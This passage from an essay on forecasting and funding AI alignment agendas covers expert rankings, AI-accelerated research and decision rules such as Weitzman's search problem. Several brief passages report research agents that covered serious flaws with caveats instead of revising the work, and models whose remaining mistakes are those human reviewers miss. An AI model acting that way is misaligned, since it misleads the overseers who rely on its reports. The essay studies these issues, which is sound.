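| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 2.80 |
| Interpretability foundations | 55 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 1.92 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 2.56 |

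The specialists agreed most about evaluation and monitoring, and disagreed sharply about feature and circuit analysis, the part of interpretability that tries to identify a network's basic units and how they connect. Seven people rated its importance, with a variance of 2.95. Three ratings of 1 and four of 5 would have given a variance of about 4.6. Yet the specialists largely agreed that checking interpretability methods and applying them to real problems is worthwhile.

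Disagreement isn't always greatest in the most preparadigmatic areas. Embedded agency, a central topic in agent foundations, studies agents that are part of the world they reason about. It ranked 59th, but it isn't among the ten areas with the most disagreement. The eleven people who rated it were mostly lukewarm.

These ranks depend on very few ratings. All three people who rated the top area, forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow, gave it the maximum 5 for importance. One more rating of 3 would have moved it to joint fourth, and a rating of 1 to joint fourteenth. The survey also asked people to rate only the areas they knew, and O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who had published in those areas. Different people therefore rated different areas, and many may have rated their own. Cortes and Lawrence could estimate how lenient each reviewer was because they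 had about 6,000 scores, but three or four ratings per area are too few to do that reliably.

The wording of the tractability question also favours work that can produce results within two years. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, and list nine areas that scored at least 4 for importance but much lower for tractability, including work on getting models to reveal what they know. A funder who wants early payoffs can use such a ranking largely as it is, but one willing to wait twenty years needs a ranking based on a different question.

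The best area to fund depends on the criterion used, as a more recent exercise in AI security shows. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank areas by importance and, separately, by cost-effectiveness. Both rankings could be right, but only two of the six most cost-effective areas are also among the ten most important. The most cost-effective area, a public collection of security tools and guidance, did not reach the top ten for importance. The most important was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems.

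Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of them work for a company that sells security testing and audits, services that some of the recommendations would help it sell. Standards for security testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The researchers had independent reviewers check for bias, and specialists from outside the company contributed to the ranking, so the conflict doesn't show that the ranking is wrong. But people who know enough to rank research areas, including alignment agendas, will often have a stake in one of them.

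### Agendas without a shared test

The best evidence that anyone can rank research comes from comparing similar proposals or ideas. An NIH percentile ranks a proposal against others that the same committee reviewed, usually on related subjects. Wen and colleagues compared two ideas from the same paper, using the same benchmarks. They also removed papers that weren't mainly experimental, including those that aimed at "understanding" or "rethinking" something, which was sensible for their purposes but excludes much of the work in a preparadigmatic field.

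Interpretability and agent foundations have no benchmark in common, and a result that counts as progress in one may not count in the other. Even at NeurIPS, where reviewers have similar training and mostly agree on what makes a good experiment, half of the variation in scores came from reviewers' personal opinions. That share is presumably larger in alignment, which lacks shared standards.

Averaging the opinions of many experts reduces their individual errors but can't correct an error they all share. Wen and colleagues found that people comparing two ideas were often misled when the more mathematically complex one failed. If funders are similarly impressed by mathematics, they will overrate the more theoretical alignment agendas. Or they could underrate theory because it never does well on benchmarks.

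Nobody could train a model to rank theoretical agendas the way Wen and colleagues trained theirs, because there are too few examples. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, though the early figure probably rests on a handful of papers. This count misses theorists who publish mainly on blogs, but their posts wouldn't add usable examples, because they don't come with benchmark scores either.

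The evidence applies much better to choices *within* an agenda. For example, Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes for detecting harmful requests. Wen and colleagues used the same kind of pair, with two methods and one measurable task. Interpretability researchers could predict the winner of each comparison before running it. It would take about 200 comparisons to tell reliably whether someone is right 60% of the time or only guessing. An active experimental field could produce that many in a few years.

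Experts may also know which comparisons they can make. *SciPredict* (2026) reports that scientists predicting experimental results were right about 80% of the time when they considered the result predictable, and only about 5% of the time when they didn't. The experiments were in the natural sciences, and the scientists answered questions in their own specialties, so alignment researchers may be worse at recognizing what they can't predict. Still, a funder could ask for a partial ranking. An expert might confidently rank one interpretability method above another but decline to say whether either will produce useful results before agent foundations does.

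Rankings *between* agendas are much harder to check, because alignment has perhaps one finished case. But they can be settled sooner than dates, because a ranking of two agendas is settled as soon as either one pays off. In the example with medians of 3 and 10 years and σ = 1, there is an even chance that this happens within about 2.6 years. If a funder had asked several experts to rank ten agendas, the first agenda to pay off would settle its comparisons with the other nine at once. Those nine results would all depend on a single event, so they would be much weaker evidence about the experts than nine separate tests. They would still be more evidence than anyone has now, since apparently nobody published a ranking in 2017 that put learning from human preferences ahead of, or behind, its rivals.

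## What changes when AI systems do the research?

Every base rate so far comes from research done by people. If AI systems take over much of the work, a forecaster could know exactly how long past agendas took to pay off and still be badly wrong about the next ones.

### A speed-up partway through

Suppose two agendas need 20 and 10 more years of work at today's pace, and research becomes ten times faster after three years. The remaining 17 and 7 years of work then take 1.7 and 0.7 years at the new pace. The agendas pay off after 4.7 and 3.7 years, so the gap between them shrinks from ten years to one.

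The forecaster's estimate of how much work the agenda needs now matters much less than her estimate of when the speed-up begins. If the longer agenda turns out to need 15 or 25 years of work instead of 20, it pays off after 4.2 or 5.2 years. If the speed-up begins in year 1 or year 8 instead of year 3, it pays off after 2.9 or 9.2 years. Someone who has studied the agenda for a decade might predict when it will pay off no better than someone who only follows progress in AI.

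Some work may not speed up at all. Suppose that is true of a fifth of what remains at year 3. The longer agenda then has 3.4 years of work left that continues at the old pace and 13.6 years' worth that speeds up, so it pays off after about 7.8 years, and the shorter one after about 5.0. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Even if the other four-fifths took no time, the slow fifth would limit the speed-up of the remaining work to a factor of five.

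| Scenario | Longer agenda | Shorter agenda | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 20 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Ten times faster from year 3 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Ten times faster from year 8 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| From year 3, a fifth of the remaining work not accelerated | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| From year 8, a fifth of the remaining work not accelerated | 11.4 | 8.6 | 2.8 |

A speed-up that affects both agendas equally doesn't change their order. In the earlier example with hazard rates of 6% and 3% a year, multiplying both rates by ten leaves the first agenda's chance of paying off first at two in three. An unequal speed-up can reverse the order. If all the remaining work on the 20-year agenda runs ten times faster, but more than about 16% of the remaining work on the 10-year agenda can't be sped up, the 20-year agenda pays off first.

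### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics shows how abruptly a hazard rate can change. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, hadn't known about. Seven months later, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture, a result that OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions alongside ten newer ones.

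Epoch AI then asked Bloom to choose the hardest and most interesting Erdős problems still open in August 2026, and he chose 68. To solve one, an AI system has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two on a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none. With repeated attempts and more than $220,000 of computing, Astra solved five. On 1 September, Epoch AI called such breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon". Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single release by OpenAI.

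Bloom's site listed 1,217 problems in September, of which 652 were unsolved. Erdős died in 1996, so mathematicians have had at least 30 years to work on each one. If an open problem's chance of being solved was constant from year to year, it can't have been much above 2% a year, or fewer would still be open. At 2%, 68 problems would produce about one solution every nine months. Instead, 17 were solved within three months, about 50 times that rate. The true ratio is probably higher, because Bloom deliberately chose hard problems, and the record for famous conjectures suggests a rate of 1% a year or less.

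Extrapolating from those three months would be a mistake. Many of the solutions appeared at once because OpenAI published them together, and the 51 remaining problems are probably harder than the 17 that were solved. But a forecaster who relied on human researchers' past record in August would have been wrong by a factor of 50 almost immediately.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The company had given its model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model probably failed on most of them. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also undermined the other two, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. OpenAI corrected another 14. Kevin Buzzard,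 a number theorist, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, and only one had a proof checked in Lean.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but worries about the unchecked ones. Another mathematician said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. A proof that experts can't follow may be correct but hard to use, which matters if research must be used to pay off.

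Lean also leaves some of the checking to people. When OpenAI announced its ten earlier results, SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. Checking by people may therefore come to limit how fast mathematics advances.

OpenAI has also proposed a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on the solution and 17 on formalising and verifying it. The expert panel mentioned earlier gave AI a 60% chance of reaching this milestone by 2040. If mathematicians accept that the solution settles the problem, AI will have reached it 14 years before then.

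### Does the speed-up reach AI research?

Proofs are unusually easy to check, so progress in mathematics may be a poor guide to progress in alignment. A better guide is whether AI systems have good research taste, the ability to choose problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests experiment design and interpretation on eight problems in AI research, including choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested only describes experiments and interprets their results. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries out the experiments. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on a single chip or 120 hours of elapsed time.

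Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two attempting each problem under the same limits, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt at each problem as the baseline. They then compared how much computation the experts and the models needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it needed less than half as much computation as the experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

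The 2.3-fold speedup applies only to time spent on experiments, not to research as a whole. The quality of models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems for the participants, and picked ones with quick feedback, where scoring usually takes under ten minutes. They found no component new to the literature in 540 of the models' submissions, but they found none in the experts' submissions either.

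They also tested whether models can predict an experiment's score before anyone runs it, a small version of the problem funders face. The models saw a description of the experiment and the scores of earlier ones from the same run. Predicting that the score will stay the same gives an average error of 0.61, relative to the typical change between experiments. Because repeating an experiment gives slightly different results, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and would close 90% of it by October 2030 if the trend continued. This result and the trained model that Wen and colleagues used to pick the better of two ideas suggest that AI could improve forecasts of research as well as speed up the research. So far, the evidence is about single experiments with a score.

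The most direct evidence for alignment itself comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers gave teams of five AI agents the task of reducing ten known failures in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken beliefs). The agents read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked its scores on several benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents never saw.

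Chen and colleagues also paid 28 alignment researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one for all seven, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers couldn't see their results and revise their ideas, and each of the agents' winning scores was the best of about 150.

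In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This approach could save people a lot of time, but the test covered only the same ten failures. Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because failures in more capable systems may show up only after days of work, and each attempt to fix them would take much longer than half an hour.

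AI agents have done much worse on questions that no benchmark can settle. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering and started with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but they abandoned the promising ones after small, weak tests. They repeatedly asked AI reviewers for criticism, but when the reviewers found serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol led to similar problems.

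Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. Newer models may also do better. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions. The median chance they gave of a paper good enough for a weak acceptance was 30%, which is consistent with two rejections. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

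### Work without a score

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute give a more general reason to expect alignment to gain less. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Capabilities researchers can train a model, test it and try again, but alignment researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. They have to use indirect tests and judge what the results show about how the system would behave if released.

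People make systematic mistakes in some of these judgements. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if AI systems learn from human approval, their remaining mistakes will be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. For a forecaster, this creates the risk of a false payoff, where people wrongly believe an agenda has made a system safe.

A little evidence suggests that models do worse without a score. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the model on four of their problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts in the baseline could see their scores, so the models' true disadvantage may be smaller.

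If hiding the score halves the multiplier, and the multiplier keeps doubling every three months, work without a visible score is only about three months behind work with one. That estimate is probably too optimistic for agent foundations, where researchers don't agree on what a score should measure. The four problems still had a score, and the models could guess roughly what it measured and build their own tests.

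Most agendas contain both kinds of work. AI systems may soon prove many of the theorems that agent foundations researchers can state, and Lean can check the proofs, but someone still has to find definitions worth proving theorems about. AI systems may start to do that too. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model posed some of its own questions, because they think the questions were too specialised, or too contrary to expert opinion, for people at the company to have thought of them. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked.

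Interpretability has more work that a computer can score, such as counting how many planted flaws a tool finds. So a funder could be right that agent foundations has less work left than interpretability and still be wrong about which will pay off first. In the earlier example, just 16% of the shorter agenda's remaining work was enough to reverse the order. The evidence so far suggests that work without a clear test gains less from AI, but it is too limited to show whether the difference will last for months or decades.

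### Handing over an unfinished agenda

If AI systems will eventually do most of the work, people may have reason to start research that they can't finish. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir Nesov, 2025) argues that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can give later AI researchers a direction to pursue. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to work on. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations, since interpretability is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

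For Nesov to be right, the early work has to make AI systems pursue something valuable that they would otherwise have neglected or misunderstood, because the work itself saves little time. If nobody works on the 20-year agenda until research speeds up in year 3, it pays off after 5.0 years instead of 4.7, so three years of human work bring the payoff forward by less than four months.

Chen and colleagues found no such benefit. Their agents did about as well in thirty runs where they started from a human researcher's idea as in thirty where they chose their own direction. But the agents already had benchmarks to aim at and a literature to read, so they had little need for direction. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%. They tried this only once, but the result fits Nesov's view that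 earlier human research can help AI systems do research.

In the comments on the post, Nikola Jurkovic objected that someone has to choose to assign AI systems to the agenda. If AI company leaders don't respect the agenda, he thought, the work on it will probably have been wasted. Wentworth replied that researchers outside the companies could use publicly available models. Other commenters doubted that this would be enough, because the companies control far more computing power and may stop selling access to their best models. In late November, nearly two months after OpenAI published its mathematics manuscripts, the company still had not released the model that wrote them, which gives the commenters' doubt some support.

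The commenter Charbel-Raphaël guessed that if powerful AI is coming soon, long-term research is about ten times less useful, partly because people could spend the same time on policy or the safety of existing systems. He also worried that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe Nesov. Another commenter objected that the AI systems doing the research wouldn't be trustworthy. That is a serious problem for agent foundations in particular, because people would find it hard to tell whether a persuasive result was sound.

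Nesov's case is stronger if people concentrate on the work that AI can't speed up. Suppose AI can't speed up a fifth of the 20 years of work, and researchers can do the parts in any order. If they spend the three years before the speed-up on that fifth, the agenda takes 5.6 years, compared with 8.3 if they spend them on work that AI will soon do ten times faster. Jurkovic similarly suggested putting off engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes much less effort. But researchers have to predict which parts AI will be slow to take over, and most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues asked made wrong predictions about the engineering.

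## Do decisions need estimates even when the estimates are poor?

A funder with $10 million for alignment research has to spend it long before anyone knows whether forecasts of payoff times are accurate. Suppose she gives $7 million to interpretability and $3 million to agent foundations. Some people would say that she has made an estimate, because the split makes sense only if she expects more from interpretability, and that she can only choose whether to state it openly.

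### What a budget reveals

This argument doesn't show which estimates she holds, because many different estimates fit the same budget. Suppose the value of giving an agenda *x* dollars is *w* × ln *x*, where the weight *w* combines the agenda's chance of paying off, the value of the payoff and how soon it would come. The best split is then proportional to the weights, so her budget implies that interpretability has 2.3 times the weight of agent foundations. If the value is *w* × √*x* instead, the best split is proportional to the squares of the weights, and the same budget implies a ratio of only 1.5.

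Even if we knew the ratio, we couldn't infer from it when she expects the research to pay off. A ratio of 2.3 could mean she thinks interpretability is more likely to pay off, that its payoff would be larger, or that it would come sooner.

She may also have decided without any estimate, perhaps by copying last year's budget. Someone can toss a coin to choose between two agendas without judging them equally good.

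A weaker claim is still true. If the funder knows anything about which agenda is better, she will do worse on average by ignoring that information than by using it properly, and how much worse depends on how good the information is.

### What a noisy estimate is worth

Suppose the natural logarithms of true payoff times have a standard deviation of 1 across agendas, so about two-thirds of agendas are within a factor of 2.7 of the median. Suppose also that a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 2 on the same logarithmic scale. Her estimates are then very poor, because a typical error multiplies or divides the true time by about seven.

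If both distributions are bell curves and the errors are independent of the true times, the best use of her estimate is to pull it towards the base rate. The weight on the estimate is

1² / (1² + 2²) = 1/5

and the other four-fifths goes to the base rate. If she says that one agenda will pay off ten times faster than another, the funder should expect it to be 10^(1/5), or about 1.6, times faster. That still gives it about a 64% chance of paying off first. If the base rate is a median of 20 years and the forecaster says two, the funder should expect about 12.6.

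Estimates this poor are more useful than one might expect when there are several agendas to choose from. The last column of this table compares the typical wait (the geometric mean) for the agenda estimated to be fastest of ten with that for one picked at random.

| Standard deviation of errors | Weight on the estimate | "Ten times faster" becomes | Wait for the fastest-looking of ten, as a share of the wait for a random one |
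|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 times | 21% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3.2 times | 34% |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1.6 times | 50% |
| 4 | 1/17 | 1.1 times | 69% |
| Pure noise | 0 | no difference | 100% |

When the errors are twice as large as the real differences between agendas, choosing by the estimates still halves the typical wait. But if the funder takes the winning estimate literally, she will be badly disappointed. The agenda with the best estimate of the ten will typically look about 31 times faster than average but turn out to be only twice as fast. With a base rate of 20 years, she would expect a result in under eight months and typically wait ten years. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it happens even when each forecast is as likely to be too late as too early.

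Shrinkage can also change which field is expected to pay off first. Suppose a forecaster predicts that agent foundations will pay off in four years and interpretability in six, and the base rate for both is 20 years. If her errors have a standard deviation of 2 for agent foundations and 0.5 for interpretability, the shrunken estimates are about 14.5 years for agent foundations and 7.6 for interpretability.

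To do any of this, the funder has to know how reliable the estimates are, and nobody has measured that for alignment agendas. A sceptic who calls the estimates noise is claiming they deserve no weight. The evidence on rankings from other fields makes a weight of exactly zero unlikely, but we can't tell from it whether the right weight is a fifth or a fiftieth.

### Which project to try first

A funder who has shrunk her estimates still has to use them to make a decision. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). A searcher named Pandora has several closed boxes, each containing an unknown prize. The boxes can differ in how much they cost to open and how long she must wait to see what is inside. She opens them one at a time, stops when she likes, and keeps only the best prize she has found.

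Weitzman's example is a company that wants a cheaper way to make something and will use only one new process. Developing the alpha process costs 15 and takes one period, and it saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10% a period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the company should start with omega, because that plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

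Alpha is the better project, but it will still be available if omega fails. The only reason to try a particular project now rather than later is the chance of a payoff good enough to end the search, so its place in the order doesn't depend on how bad its bad outcomes are. Weitzman concludes that projects with a small chance of a large payoff are often good ones to try early.

His general rule gives each box a reservation value, which is the sure prize that would leave the searcher indifferent between keeping it and opening the box. For a project that costs *c* and yields a prize *R* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, call the sure prize *z*. The wait leaves a share *b* of the value of whatever she ends up with. She is indifferent when

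*z* = −*c* + *b*[*pR* + (1 − *p*)*z*]

and solving for *z* gives

*z* = (*bpR* − *c*) / (1 − *b*(1 − *p*))

She should open the boxes in order of reservation value, highest first, and stop when the best prize so far is worth more than the reservation value of every unopened box. Each reservation value depends only on its own box, so she never has to compare whole plans.

The share *b* is the discount factor, which for a company reflects interest. Weitzman notes that 1 − *b* can also represent the chance of a catastrophe that destroys all the prizes and ends the search. That interpretation suits alignment, where the main risk in waiting is that AGI may arrive before the result does. If AGI's arrival has a constant hazard rate of 0.2 a year, the discount factor for a wait of *t* years is *e*^(−0.2*t*).

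Suppose a safe agenda has a discount factor of *b* = 0.9, which means a wait of about six months, with *p* = 0.5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 1. Its reservation value is 6.4. A long shot has *p* = 0.1, *R* = 100 and *c* = 1. If its *b* is 0.6, its reservation value is 10.9 and the funder should start with it. If its *b* is 0.3, its reservation value is 2.7 and she should start with the safe agenda.

The order changes at a discount factor of about 0.47, which corresponds to the long shot taking 3.8 years. She therefore only needs to judge whether it will take more or less time than that, not predict a date. The table gives the value of each order, assuming she follows Weitzman's rule after the first result.

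| Long shot takes | Its reservation value | Starting with the long shot is worth | Starting with the safe agenda is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 27.3 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| 2.5 years | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 years | 5.9 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 5 years | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 6 years | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 years | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.7 |

The easiest errors to make also do the least damage. A funder who expects the long shot to take three and a half years when it takes four will choose the wrong order and lose about 3% of the value. She would lose a third of the value only if she started with the long shot and it took six years.

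She doesn't have to be certain about the payoff time either. Weitzman shows that she can use the average discount factor if the factor is random but independent of everything else. If the payoff time is lognormal with a standard deviation of 1 in the logarithm, the order changes at a median of about 3.6 years instead of 3.8.

The threshold depends on the other numbers, though. Halving either the long shot's chance of success or its prize lowers the threshold to about two years. Halving the rate at which the deadline arrives raises it to about seven. The prize may be the hardest of these to judge, since research payoffs can be heavy-tailed and the 100 in the example is a guess. So the funder needs to know less about the payoff time, but she still has to estimate the other quantities.

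### Where alignment breaks the rule

Weitzman acknowledges that many of his assumptions are unrealistic, and most of those don't hold in alignment research. The most important is that the searcher opens one box at a time and keeps only one prize. Alignment researchers pursue many agendas at once, and a good interpretability tool doesn't make a better training method worthless. If the two payoffs are additive and the funder can afford both agendas, she doesn't have to rank them. She should fund the long shot whenever its expected value exceeds its cost, as it does in the example for any wait of up to 11.5 years.

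Weitzman's model also assumes that the searcher collects her prize only when she stops searching, whereas a company can use a safety tool as soon as it works. Weitzman points out that when benefits can arrive during the search, it may be best to start with a cheap, low-risk project that brings modest benefits while the search continues.

His searcher pays the whole cost in advance too, but a funder can usually stop paying for an agenda that is going badly. Longer agendas also tend to cost more, so she can't vary an agenda's payoff time while holding its cost fixed.

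Weitzman's rule requires the boxes to be independent, but alignment agendas aren't. If researchers found that AI systems form much the same concepts as people, both Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions and interpretability would look more promising. Weitzman thinks such links favour opening a box that is informative about others, but he found no simple rule for how much. He also assumes that the searcher knows the odds for every box. This is less of a problem, because *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that choosing by reservation values remains optimal for a large class of ways of learning the odds during the search.

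Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops another assumption by letting the searcher take a box without looking inside. A company does something similar if it relies on an alignment method before researchers have shown that the method works. Doval finds that the best order for opening boxes and the best time to stop can then differ from those given by Weitzman's rule.

A fixed deadline would also cause trouble for Weitzman's rule. If AGI were certain to arrive in two years, there might be time for only one project, and his company would choose alpha. He suggests a high discount rate as a rough substitute for a binding deadline. He recommends the rule as a rough planning guide, which seems about right for a funder too.

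### Lotteries and equal shares

If funders can't judge research in advance, they could award grants by lottery. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, the philosopher Shahar Avin tested this idea with a computer simulation. Each point on a map represents a possible project, and its height represents the significance of the project's result. Scientists whose grants have run out compete with newcomers for money. When a scientist finishes a project, she moves to the highest neighbouring point.

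Avin compared several ways of choosing whom to fund. One imitates peer review by favouring projects that look good given the results of similar past projects, and another is a lottery in which every candidate has the same chance. In his model, a discovery lowers the value of repeating it and can raise the value of projects elsewhere on the map of possible projects. An earlier version of the model, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, found that using past results worked slightly better than a lottery on small maps. On large maps, the lottery did much better, because past results gave little information about most of the map and relying on them kept funding in the part already explored.

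A preparadigmatic field resembles a large map, so this supports the sceptic. But in Avin's model, all scientists have the same ability and the lottery gives out many grants. A funder who picks only two of ten alignment agendas at random has about a 62% chance of missing both of the best two.

Avin's policy proposal is less radical than a pure lottery. In *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (2018), he discusses a study of 2,705 proposals to Australia's medical research council, in which each panel's scores were repeatedly redrawn at random from those its members had given. Across the draws, 9% of proposals always won funding, 61% never did, and 29% sometimes did. Avin suggests that funders accept the clear winners, reject the clear losers and hold a lottery for the rest. He argues that panels already do roughly this, but at much greater expense. In one round, applicants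 to the same council spent an estimated 550 working years on their proposals, worth about 14% of the research budget.

Some funders have tried using a lottery for part of the selection. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) mentions two such schemes in New Zealand and one at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation.

A lottery that sorts proposals into three groups still needs estimates, because someone has to do the sorting. Entering every proposal in the lottery would remove that need but ignore whatever reviewers know. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV* concludes that peer review predicts future impact substantially better than chance, though it leaves much of the variation in impact unexplained. A lottery makes most sense where a better estimate isn't worth the effort of getting it.

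Funders could also divide the money equally. *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution than Baseline Funding?* (Sakamoto, 2023) compares lotteries with small, regular grants to every scientist, which could support long-term work because the money is stable. Neither method requires an estimate of when research will pay off. When applied to research agendas, though, both depend on how the funder divides the field. Under equal division, interpretability gets a tenth of the money if the funder counts it as one of ten agendas, but a quarter if she splits it into three, making twelve in total.

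### Learning from what happens

The essayist Gwern argues for giving up on predicting when a technology will succeed, without giving up on estimates. *Timing Technology* discusses a 1988 book about MIT's Media Lab, whose researchers were right about much of what computers would later do. Hardly any of them got rich from it, because they were a few years too early or too late. People had imagined virtual reality by the 1950s, and spent decades and a great deal of money on it before screens and sensors were cheap enough.

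Gwern therefore recommends treating the choice among technologies as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and has to divide her plays between the ones that have paid well and the ones she knows little about. One good method, Thompson sampling, is to choose each machine with a probability equal to her current estimate of the chance that it is the best. She tries everything at first, gradually concentrates on the winners, and still tries the others occasionally. If the odds can change, she should try the others more often.

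This method needs probabilities but not dates. If the shrunken estimate gives one of two agendas a 64% chance of being better, a funder using Thompson sampling would choose it 64% of the time. She also needs frequent results to learn from. Suppose one agenda has a 5% chance of paying off each year and another has 2%. The chance of ten years without a payoff is 60% for the first and 82% for the second, so a decade of failure is only about 1.4 times as likely with the worse agenda. She could learn faster from partial results, but alignment researchers often disagree about what counts as one.

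Some evidence suggests that exploring is useful where results are frequent. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific labs allocate their resources, estimates that the labs would have produced substantially less and received fewer citations if they had not explored.

Gwern's advice to revisit failed ideas is easier to follow. A funder could record what stopped each abandoned agenda and look at it again when the obstacle disappears, for example when AI systems can prove theorems that people couldn't. She wouldn't have to predict when that will happen, but she would need to know why the agenda failed, and even Soares couldn't say why MIRI's private projects did.

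Early work is less risky for a researcher than for an entrepreneur, because a theorem remains proved even if nobody can use it for five years, while a company that launches a product five years too early may go bankrupt.

### Testing the doubtful part first

Jacob Steinhardt's advice in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* is about the order of tasks *within* a project. If every part has to work, people tend to do the easy parts first and then discover that the hard part is impossible. He recommends doing first whatever gives the most information per unit of time. For a task that takes time *T* and succeeds with probability *p*, he measures this by the rate at which it would reveal a failure:

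λ = ln(1/*p*) / *T*

In one of his examples, an easy task takes half an hour and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. Their failure rates are 0.21 and 0.23 an hour, so the hard task should come first, by a small margin. This assumes that a failure can show up at any moment. If people learn whether a task has failed only at the end, the easy one should come first, but this saves only six minutes on average. As in Weitzman's example, the order matters little when the two options are close.

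Steinhardt's method uses estimates of how likely a task is to succeed and how long it will take. Sceptics doubt these kinds of estimates, but he needs them only for small tasks. He says that with practice, his time estimates are off by about 30% on average, though some errors are much larger. He sorts chances of success into rough groups, and he says the numbers in his examples are made up.

The main doubt about an alignment agenda is often whether anyone could use the result. Suppose a new interpretability method would take 12 months to build, with an 80% chance of success. Finding out whether a safety team would benefit from it would take three months, and the chance that one would benefit is 30%. Building first takes 14.4 months on average, because the build usually succeeds and the researchers must then check whether the method is useful, while checking first takes 6.6 months.

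Steinhardt suggests testing a method before it exists by "cheating" on a difficult component to see how well the whole could work. For example, researchers could plant a flaw in a small model, give the safety team a correct explanation of it, and see whether that makes the flaw easier to fix. If a perfect explanation doesn't help, a new way to produce explanations won't either. A funder could pay for such a test without predicting when the whole agenda will produce useful results, although agent foundations may have few parts that anyone can test this early.

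### Ranges instead of single numbers

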